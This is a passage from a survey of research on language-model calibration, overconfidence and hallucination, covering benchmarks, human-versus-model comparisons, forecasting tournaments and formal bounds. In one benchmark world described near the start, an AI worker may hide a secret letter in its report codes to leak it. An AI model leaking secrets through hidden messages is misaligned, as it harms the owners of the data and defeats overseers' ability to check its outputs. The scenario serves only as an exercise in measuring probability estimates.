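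Rounded confidence figures are a smaller flaw. The chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their LifeEval responses, and the reasoning models did so in 61.1%. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a figure by at most 2.5 points, so it can't account for a gap of almost 25 points on the one-year questions. But it gives many answers the same confidence, so confidence can't be used to rank those answers by trustworthiness.

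### Tests with a known probability for every case

Life tables are public, so a model can memorize them. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoided the problem by inventing three small worlds and writing the rules themselves. In the first, a committee accepts or rejects a research paper. In the second, a company defaults on its debts or pays them. In the third, an AI worker may have leaked a secret letter. The model reads a memo that reveals only some of the facts. The researchers know how likely every combination of facts is, so they can calculate the exact probability of the outcome:

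P(outcome given memo) = P(memo and outcome) / P(memo)

The easiest case to work through is the leak, in which a worker may hide a secret letter in the 16-letter code it files each report under. Half the time it writes the secret letter at a certain place in the code, and otherwise all the letters are random. Suppose the memo narrows the secret letter down to e, f, g or h, and the code has an h at that place. The chance of an h there is 1/4 if the worker is leaking and 1/26 if it isn't, so the probability of a leak is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/26), which is 26/30, or about 87%. The place isn't given in the memo. In the main comparison, models had to work out the rules of each world from 25 solved examples.

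With a single outcome per case, nobody could tell that 87% is the right answer. The worker either leaked the letter or didn't, and a model that reported 99% would get the better score 87% of the time. Over many cases a proper scoring rule would expose the exaggeration, but the comparison would still depend on which outcomes happened to occur. Dai and colleagues instead calculate the KL divergence between the true probability p and the reported probability q:

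KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The KL divergence is zero only when the reported probability q equals the true probability p. If the true probability is 87%, the divergence is 0.05 for a report of 95% and 0.23 for a report of 99%. Unlike ECE, KL also penalizes a forecaster who gives every case the average rate.

Of 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities for paper acceptance, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two worlds. Giving models solved examples sometimes made their estimates less accurate. For paper acceptance, GPT-5.6 Luna's average KL divergence from the true probabilities rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50, while it fell from 0.248 to 0.203 for Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text. KL divergence measures the size of an error but not its direction, so it is unclear from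 these figures whether Luna became overconfident or underconfident.

Because Dai and colleagues knew the exact probabilities, they could also check the evaluation methods. They applied a standard measure, which compares forecasts with sampled outcomes within subgroups, to the true probabilities and found some miscalibration at every sample size they tried. In another experiment, they gave AI agents access to the test answers. The agents could then predict every outcome correctly, which no forecaster without the answers could expect to do because the outcomes are partly random. But when scored against the true probabilities, the agents' choices were worse than the best available from the memos.

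ProbabilityBench measures how well a model uses memos with fixed wording to estimate the chance of an event in an invented world. It doesn't measure how sure a model is of a date or court ruling it has just stated. The 16 models tested didn't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models at the end of 2026.

### Ranges that should contain the truth

Language models also give ranges that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) gave small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer to each question is a power of ten, 10¹³ in this case, and the models gave ranges meant to contain it with a stated probability. Their 99% ranges contained the right answer only 65% of the time on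 average.

Asking GPT-4o-mini for more certainty made almost no difference. Its ranges contained the truth 63% of the time when the target was 90%, 59% when it was 95%, and 64% when it was 99%. Alpert and Raiffa's students had shown the same insensitivity to the target.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it uses only part of its own probability distribution, a "perception tunnel" that leaves out the extremes. If that part holds a share β of the probability, a range that covers 99% of it covers only 0.99 × β of the whole distribution. With β at 0.65, the predicted coverage for targets of 90%, 95% and 99% is 59%, 62% and 64%, which roughly fits GPT-4o-mini's results. But the tunnel is an assumption chosen to fit this kind of pattern, which could have other causes.

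GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities were more spread out than its stated ranges. Ranges built from the probabilities it gave to each possible power of ten contained the truth 85%, 89% and 90% of the time for the three targets. The token probabilities thus held information about the model's uncertainty that its stated ranges left out.

A correction called conformal prediction closed the remaining gap. The researchers took questions with known answers and measured how far the correct answer fell outside each range. They then widened every new range at both ends by the distance that would have been enough for 99% of those questions. Coverage rose to about 99%, and a score that penalizes both wide ranges and misses improved by 54%. Because every range grows by the same amount, the correction doesn't show which estimates are bad. It is also reliable only if the new questions are of the same kind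 as the old ones.

### Do weaker models overrate themselves more?

In Michael and colleagues' study, the models that were bad at logic puzzles were also the most overconfident about them. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, argue that this pattern is general and resembles the one Kruger and Dunning described in people. They gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four standard tests, 24,000 trials in all, and asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

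| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 0.185 | 0.011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.122 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.272 | 0.175 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 0.726 | 0.104 |

The case depends largely on Kimi K2, whose results look faulty. It got 6.6% right on HellaSwag, where each question has four options and random guessing would get about 25%. A model is very unlikely to do that badly unless something went wrong in reading its answers. Some of the confidence data also look wrong. Ghosh and Panday report a mean confidence of 86.0 and a standard deviation of 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but on a scale from 0 to 100, that mean allows a standard deviation of at most √(86 × 14), or 34.7. They treat this spread as a sign that the model adjusts its confidence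 to the question.

Even with clean data, the comparison would be weak evidence of a Dunning-Kruger effect. Krueger and Mueller's objection to the human study applies here too, because three of the four models reported more than 95% confidence on average. When confidence is nearly constant, overconfidence has to grow as accuracy falls. The last column of the table also doesn't show that weaker models were worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. All four correlations are low, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, has the lowest.

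### Current models and the decision to answer

The most recent public figures for leading models mostly cover whether the models answer at all, and don't include a stated probability. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs the best-documented of these tests. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The questions have short, exact answers that only an expert would be likely to know. Models can't search the web, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

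With c, p, i and a for the numbers in those four groups, the main measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A hallucination here is a wrong answer from a model that could have declined to answer. Answering serves as the sign of confidence, so the test can count confident errors but can't measure calibration error.

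The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get fully right, so a user's chance of receiving a wrong answer can be much lower. For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% and an accuracy of 67.2%. The model therefore gave wrong answers to about 24% of all questions (0.726 × 32.8%). It declined to answer another 6.6%.

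The published figures allow the same calculation for three other Claude models. The rows don't add up to 100% because some answers were partly correct or missing.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | First | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | First | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | First | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
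| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score of 36 models in November 2025, when only three scored above zero. Claude Fable 5 had a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered far more questions correctly, leaving fewer to get wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong answers than Claude Fable 5, and its net score was the same.

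Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 43 to 67 probably understates the improvement. High scores in general are unlikely to come from memorized test answers, because across 86 models, scores on the published questions were almost identical to scores on the secret ones. Claude Fable 5.2 still answered roughly one question in eight incorrectly after being told to decline if unsure.

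Google's models have changed more. In late 2025 The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, the same as for two earlier Gemini models. On v1.1 two versions of Gemini 4 have a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model, but they also give fewer right answers. Their net scores are no higher than 64, the third-best on the leaderboard. Given how few errors they make, this means they got at most about 66% of the questions right, compared with 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. Which is preferable depends on how much harm an error would do. A lawyer checking a citation might want Gemini 4's low hallucination rate, while someone compiling a first list of leads might accept more errors to get more answers.

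A model can get a hallucination rate of zero by declining every question, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model performs well. A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate (1%) on an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

Measured hallucination rates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra differ widely between tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement in September 2026 first listed a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI changed these to 2% and 9.4% within hours. OpenAI said that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. GPT-6 Astra hallucinates less than GPT-5.6 Sol in both sources, but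 their rates for it are too far apart to both describe how often users will meet a false statement. The 51% rate is for expert questions answered without web search, and is probably too pessimistic for everyday use.

Many capability tests don't reward caution. One example is HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from the very difficult test Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis scores it on accuracy alone, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a confident wrong answer gets the same score as an admission of ignorance. In the firm's overall index of model intelligence, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate for 5%.

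## Experiments that gave people and models the same tasks

People and language models are both overconfident on many tests, but they usually take different ones, so those results can't show which is more overconfident. A few research teams have given both the same questions. In the broadest comparison, the psychologists Cash and colleagues ran five studies with 992 participants between November 2023 and March 2025. They entered the same tasks by hand into the free versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini (called Bard in the first study) and, in the last two studies, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Each person and model gave a confidence rating for every answer and estimated their total score.

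### Football, Oscars, sketches and trivia

In the first study, about 50 people a week predicted the winners of that week's American football games, for ten weeks. They got 60.6% right and expected to get 58.7%, so they were slightly underconfident. ChatGPT-3.5, which made one set of predictions a week, got 66.4% right and expected 67.1%. Bard got 56.7% right and expected 65.7%, but with only ten sets of predictions, the gap was not quite statistically significant.

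The second study took place the day before the 2024 Oscars. The 106 participants picked winners in nine categories with five nominees each. On average, they predicted they would get 4.29 right and got 3.65. Over 15 runs, ChatGPT-3.5 predicted an average of 5.83 and got 5.20. People overestimated their score by 0.64 and ChatGPT by 0.63, but only the human result was statistically significant, mainly because there were many more people than runs. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's average prediction and average score were both 6.13 because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In a typical run, its prediction was off by 0.80 categories.

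In the other three studies, people and models estimated their score after a short practice round and again after the main round, without seeing any scores in between. In one, 164 people guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted, and each model did the task 30 times. In another, 110 people answered 22 trivia questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. In the last, another 110 people answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, based largely on unpublished data so that nobody could look up the answers. The models took each of these two quizzes 100 times. "Average error" in the table is the average distance between the estimated and actual scores for each person or model run.

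| Task | Who | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
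| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 30 university questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
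| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

### Do only people learn from the task?

In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a July 2025 news story from Carnegie Mellon University, Bittel wrote that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. The sketch results fit that summary, but the results of the two quizzes don't. People's average error fell significantly on the sketches, but the drop on the university questions could have been chance (p = 0.07), and the error rose slightly on the trivia questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved significantly on both quizzes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on the trivia questions, where it was underconfident both before and after the quiz.

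People and Haiku lowered their estimates after every task, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs. Whether this made the estimates more accurate depended on where they started, so the consistent direction alone doesn't show that they learned from experience. Raising its estimate made Sonnet more accurate on the trivia questions, where its first estimate was too low, but less accurate on the university questions, where its first estimate was nearly right. People's first estimate on the trivia questions was also nearly right, but they then lowered it to 9.7 out of 22, which is less than the 11 they could expect from tossing a coin.

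People's results on the sketches are better evidence of learning. Their average estimate fell by only 0.23 sketches, but their average error fell by 0.59. If everyone had lowered their estimate by the same amount, the average error could have fallen by at most 0.23, so some people's estimates must have moved towards their own scores by more than that. Some of the improvement may come from extreme first guesses becoming more moderate, since the spread of the estimates also shrank. A uniform shift could explain the size of every other improvement, by people or models.

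### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Cash and colleagues measured discrimination with AUROC in two ways. They calculated one AUROC from all of a group's answers, and they also averaged the separate AUROCs of individual people or runs (shown in brackets).

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Sonnet | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.52 (0.62) | 0.55 (0.61) | 0.60 (0.62) | – | – |
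| Oscars | 0.58 (0.68) | 0.75 (0.79) | 0.58 (0.63) | – | – |
| Sketches | 0.79 (0.83) | 0.76 (0.77) | 0.74 (0.83) | – | – |
| Trivia | 0.50 (0.55) | 0.57 (0.60) | 0.62 (0.62) | 0.65 (0.66) | 0.48 (0.57) |
| University | 0.52 (0.57) | 0.54 (0.55) | 0.58 (0.57) | 0.52 (0.53) | 0.54 (0.53) |

Pooling can make people look worse because they use the confidence scale differently from one another. Suppose a cautious person gives 60% to a right answer and 50% to a wrong one, and a bold person gives 100% and 90%. Each separates right from wrong perfectly, but the bold person gives the wrong answer more confidence than the cautious person gives the right one, so the pooled AUROC is only 0.75. Runs of a single model tend to use the scale similarly, so pooling usually lowers the model's AUROC less.

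Models discriminated better than people by both measures in four cases: ChatGPT on the Oscars, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet on the trivia questions. By the averaged measure, people did better than ChatGPT on the sketches and better than both Claude models on the university questions. The trivia result is weak evidence about people's self-knowledge in general, because they got 11.5 out of 22 right, which is close to chance, and someone who is guessing has no reason to be more confident in one answer than another.

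### A hundred runs are not a hundred people

Cash and colleagues point out that repeated conversations with one model aren't independent in the way that different people are. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100 times is closer to asking one person 100 times than to asking 100 people. Before the trivia quiz, the standard deviation of estimates was 3.78 questions for people and 0.62 for Sonnet.

Someone who knows they are guessing on all 22 questions should estimate a score of 11, but luck will still put that estimate off by about 1.85 on average. Over 110 people, this luck averages out. A model that mostly repeats its answers gets nearly the same score every time, so its luck with these particular questions is counted 100 times. The study found that the models' estimates were closer than people's in 13 comparisons and further off in seven. That result is therefore less secure than the study's significance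 tests suggest.

People and models with similar average overconfidence can also be overconfident on different questions. On the sketches, people and ChatGPT-4 were overconfident about the same words, with a correlation of 0.91. On the trivia questions, the correlation between people and any of the four models was at most 0.11, although most pairs of models were overconfident about the same questions. On the university questions, the correlation between people and models was between 0.51 and 0.67. A person's sense of which questions are hard may therefore be a good guide to a model's confident errors on one task but useless on another.

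All of these models are now old. Cash and colleagues suggest that the newer versions they tested during the study were no better at judging themselves, but they changed the task each time they changed the models, so their data can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task.

### A quiz with buzzers

People can also show confidence by choosing when to answer. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used this in a trivia competition with 243 questions. Each question has at least five sentences of clues that start hard and get easier, and a team can buzz in at any point. In the researchers' example, a right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five. The correct answer is Van Gogh's self-portraits, and the first clue is an obscure one about an artist who cloned part of a man's body. GPT-4o buzzed too early and answered "Rodin statues", while the human team waited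 and got it right.

The competition had 17 human teams and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct. Of the 93 matches, 55 set people against a model and 38 were between human teams. Beforehand, the researchers had recorded each model's guess and token probabilities after every clue. A model "buzzed" once its confidence passed a threshold they had chosen.

The best quarter of the human teams buzzed correctly at more than twice the rate of the best model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also buzzed with wrong answers substantially more often than people did, especially early in a question. Some of the models' wrong answers were stranger than any that people gave. For a question about Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, models suggested a theorem by Fermat and a children's novel.

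Sung and colleagues' own score, CalScore, gives extra weight to early errors:

CalScore = 1 − r(average over clues of (1 − h) × g × c)

Here c is the model's confidence in its guess at a given clue, and g is 1 if the guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. The term h is the share of human buzzes up to that point that were correct, and r rescales the average to run from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better. If a model is wrong with 90% confidence, the clue contributes 0.9 × (−1) × 0.9 = −0.81 to the average when h is 0.1, but only −0.18 when h is 0.8. This weighting reflects the idea that users are less likely to notice an error while they don't know the answer themselves.

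CalScore doesn't reward calibration. If a guess has a probability p of being right, its expected contribution to the score is (1 − h) × (2p − 1) × c. This is highest at full confidence whenever p is above one half, so a model with a 60% chance of being right maximizes its expected score by reporting 100% confidence. The score also improves when a model simply gets more answers right.

The better evidence comes from a separate survey, in which 15 players gave a guess after every clue and said whether they would buzz, so their answers are known even when they would have stayed silent. For most questions, people would have buzzed on more than half of their correct guesses, and the models on less than 45% of theirs. People were also typically less likely to buzz when their guess was wrong.

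The thresholds that the researchers set for the models don't explain this finding. The researchers had tuned them on older, easier questions to beat an average player to the buzzer, so the thresholds may have been too low for this competition. But to match people, a model would have to buzz more often when right and less often when wrong, and raising its threshold would make it buzz less often in both cases.

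The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Question writers could see GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after each sentence they wrote. They were told to keep it wrong until the last two sentences, and the researchers encouraged clues that drew confident wrong guesses. Editors checked that the clues were clear to people. Gigerenzer and his colleagues objected to this kind of selection in human quizzes, but here it put only the models at a disadvantage. On an older set of trick questions, GPT-4 was right 80% of the time after 60% of the clues. On the new ones, GPT-4 and GPT-4o stayed below 50% until at least 90% of the clues had been given.

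The players were also experienced at deciding when to buzz, so they don't represent people in general. In every subject, GPT-4o still had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than the players, while GPT-4 had a worse one. The competition shows that skilled people can beat 2024 models at recognising when they know an answer, on questions that exploit those models' weaknesses. It doesn't show how often the models would make confident errors on ordinary questions.

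### Flat confidence and the hard-easy effect

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o with the published results of people who took Moore and Healy's quizzes. They couldn't get the original questions, so they gave the models multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology instead, at high-school, college and expert level. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but the models' confidence varied much less with difficulty than people's did.

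Llama-3-70B got 35% of the expert physics questions and 90% of the high-school biology questions right. Its calibration errors imply that its mean confidence was about 82% in physics and about 90% in biology. Its confidence fell by only about 0.15 points for each point that its accuracy fell. In Moore and Healy's results, people's estimates of their own scores fell by 0.88 points for each point that their scores fell.

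Even a model that reported 80% confidence for every answer would show a hard-easy effect on these questions, because its confidence would vary less than its accuracy. So finding the effect in both people and models is weak evidence that it has the same cause in both. How far confidence falls as questions get harder matters more. Moore and Healy think people's confidence falls less than their accuracy because of the influence of prior expectations, whereas Xu and colleagues suspect that Llama and Claude default to a standard level of confidence.

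The format of the questions may explain part of the difference between people and models. People scored 0.71 out of 10 on Moore and Healy's hard quizzes, far below what guessing would earn on a multiple-choice test, so they must often have had no answer. People can easily tell they have failed a question when they can't think of an answer, but multiple-choice questions make this less obvious by always offering something to pick. But GPT-4o was also overconfident on 100 SimpleQA questions, which don't offer options, averaging 87% confidence and getting 31% right.

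Xu and colleagues then tried a method they call answer-free confidence estimation. The model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, without answering any. It answers them in response to a separate prompt. The table compares the expected calibration error of this method with that of two others: asking for an answer and a confidence level one question at a time, and asking for ten answers followed by an estimate of how many are right. The errors are averaged here over the nine sets of questions.

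| Model | Answer and confidence together | Ten answers, then an estimate | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

GPT-4o's error falls by 43% between the first and last columns. Xu and colleagues give the reduction as 58% in their text, but their detailed results show that this figure is for Claude 3 Sonnet. The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because both use estimates for groups of ten. The improvement between those columns is large for Llama and Claude but modest for GPT-4o.

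This pattern matches part of Cash and colleagues' results. ChatGPT and Gemini also gave lower estimates before each task than after it, and the earlier estimates were usually more accurate. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing answers interferes with judging confidence, but say the mechanism is still unclear.

Some of the gain comes from lower confidence alone. On college biology, where Llama-3-70B got 90% right with either method, its calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.171 when it estimated without answering. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's average estimate dropped to 25%, while its accuracy was 36%, so the method replaced severe overconfidence with moderate underconfidence. The method may help someone decide whether to use a model for a type of task, but because it gives one estimate for ten questions, it can't identify which answers are wrong.

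Xu and colleagues also tried to reproduce Moore and Healy's results on overplacement, which is overrating oneself compared with others. They told each model to play an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. The models stated higher confidence as the expert and lower confidence as the layperson, but their accuracy hardly changed. The experiment is a poor test of overplacement because the "other person's" score was the model's own score while playing the role. A real layperson would do worse on expert physics, so lower confidence for a layperson would be a sensible estimate.

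### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments include much newer models and score people and models with the same rules. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. According to Epoch AI, its questions come partly from prediction markets and partly from databases, such as economic statistics and share prices. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula for its current scale:

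Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score)

Someone who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and so an index of 50. A perfect forecaster has an index of 100.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models had already outperformed the general public's median forecast. Some months later, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported a gap of 0.017 and projected that models would close it in November 2026.

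By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, but the institute says the results fit parity better than superiority.

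However, the people and the latest models didn't answer the same questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and planned a new round for autumn 2026. To compare forecasts on different questions, it subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score and adds back the average difficulty. An error in those estimates could favour either side, and the institute warns that the comparison grows less reliable over time.

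Models may also copy market prices from their prompts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound because a model that repeats a market price can earn a good score without judging its own uncertainty. The objection applies less to the questions from databases, where 17 systems ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in July.

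The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of different questions. In spring 2026 it gave the same 99 questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI bots, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that had done best on other questions. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave the outcome / probability the professionals gave it)

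A negative score means that the professionals did better. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Their average was −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a difference of about 0.3% in probability. That difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

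Other results from 2026 are similar. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In November, Alexander judged that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that general models are about six months behind (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026).

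These scores combine calibration with discrimination, so forecasters with equal scores may not be equally well calibrated. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that it doesn't adjust its system's probabilities afterwards, because current models' forecasts are already broadly well calibrated. The top systems' success shows that AI systems can handle uncertainty about the future well, but these systems search for recent evidence, and many combine several forecasts before reporting a probability. A chatbot answering from memory does neither, and its confident errors usually concern facts that are already settled.

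### Similar results, possibly different mechanisms

Steyvers and Peters list several ways confidence may work alike in people and models. Both tend to be overconfident, and both can be about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Their evidence for this is an earlier version of Cash and colleagues' paper, so it isn't independent support. Training can improve how both people and models judge their own answers. Models also translate phrases such as "likely" into numbers much as people do on average.

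Steyvers and Peters draw a parallel between Koriat's self-consistency account and asking a model the same question repeatedly. The parallel is real but limited, because a person weighs the considerations in their own mind, whereas researchers usually collect a model's repeated answers and count how many agree. A model that states 90% confidence in a single reply may not have gone through any comparable process.

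The last similarity concerns privileged access, meaning that people know their own thoughts in a way others can't. Steyvers and Peters cite a 2024 experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than that of another model. Some researchers take this as a sign of privileged access. But a model could predict its own answer perfectly without knowing whether it is true, for example if it always gave the same wrong date.

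The differences that Steyvers and Peters propose between people and models mostly concern how a judgment of confidence arises. Researchers usually think that people form a second-order representation, which is a separate evaluation of the mental state that produced the answer. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models may not do this unless they are designed or prompted to. Models are also worse than people at keeping their own beliefs apart from a speaker's when they interpret an uncertain statement. For instance, if someone says that a false claim is "probably" true, a model's own knowledge may affect how sure it takes the speaker to be. In people, some of the processes behind confidence seem to be shared across perception, memory and reasoning, while others are specific to one of them. It is not yet known whether this is also true of models.

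Cash and colleagues add that models presumably lack mnemonic cues, which people get from the experience of answering. ChatGPT and Gemini raised their estimates after every task, which fits this explanation. Haiku's consistently lower estimates don't fit it as well, unless Haiku tends to lower its estimates however well it has done. An experiment could test this by giving a model either an easy or a hard set of questions after the same practice round. If the model's estimate rose after the easy set and fell after the hard one, it would be responding to its own performance or to the difficulty of the questions. If the estimate moved in the same direction after both sets, the change would reflect a fixed tendency rather than learning.

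## Mathematical explanations of why models guess

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to give high probability to the text in a huge collection of documents. The result is a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant. Mathematicians have proved that a base model must produce some falsehoods even if every document it learned from is true. Researchers have separately proposed that assistants still guess after post-training because of how developers score them. In this research, a hallucination is any plausible falsehood, whether or not the model states it with high confidence.

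### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write such sentences, so a good text predictor has to give them some probability. But a program that generates them at random will nearly always produce false ones, because the facts are what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary, meaning that no rule determines who ate what. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic, however, so there is no statistical reason for it to get sums wrong.

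How often a base model must invent arbitrary facts depends on the share of new statements whose facts are missing from its training data. A method devised by Alan Turing estimates this share as the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose the training data contain ten statements about birthdays: four about Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's, and one each about three unknown people. The singleton rate is 3/10, so roughly 30% of new birthday statements should state facts missing from the training data. A model that predicts this text well assigns about 30% of its probability to unseen statements. Nearly all of those statements will be false, because the model has no information about which date belongs to which person.

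Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and for a million documents the last term is only 0.007. A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. The third term is tiny for lunches, because a lunch can be described falsely in countless ways. But each true birthday has only 364 false alternatives, so for birthdays the term is 300/364, or about 0.82, and the bound is almost useless.

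The proof also assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that all the documents are true, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A model could do better if the last assumption failed, for example because people ate predictable lunches. In experiments reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), the weights of the singleton rate and miscalibration varied a lot with the model and the data. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which facts a model may get wrong than for predicting its exact error rate.

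The singleton rate can't explain everything that models make up. Models have often invented references, for example, even though published books and articles usually appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

### From judging statements to generating them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to other kinds of error and to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Its main idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

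They imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are falsehoods picked at random. Any base model can serve as a classifier for this test. If there are E possible falsehoods, a statement counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. They prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

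V is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the total probability of those same statements in the training text.

The proof treats statements above and below the cut-off separately. A falsehood above the cut-off is a classification error. The model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E, but the falsehood makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

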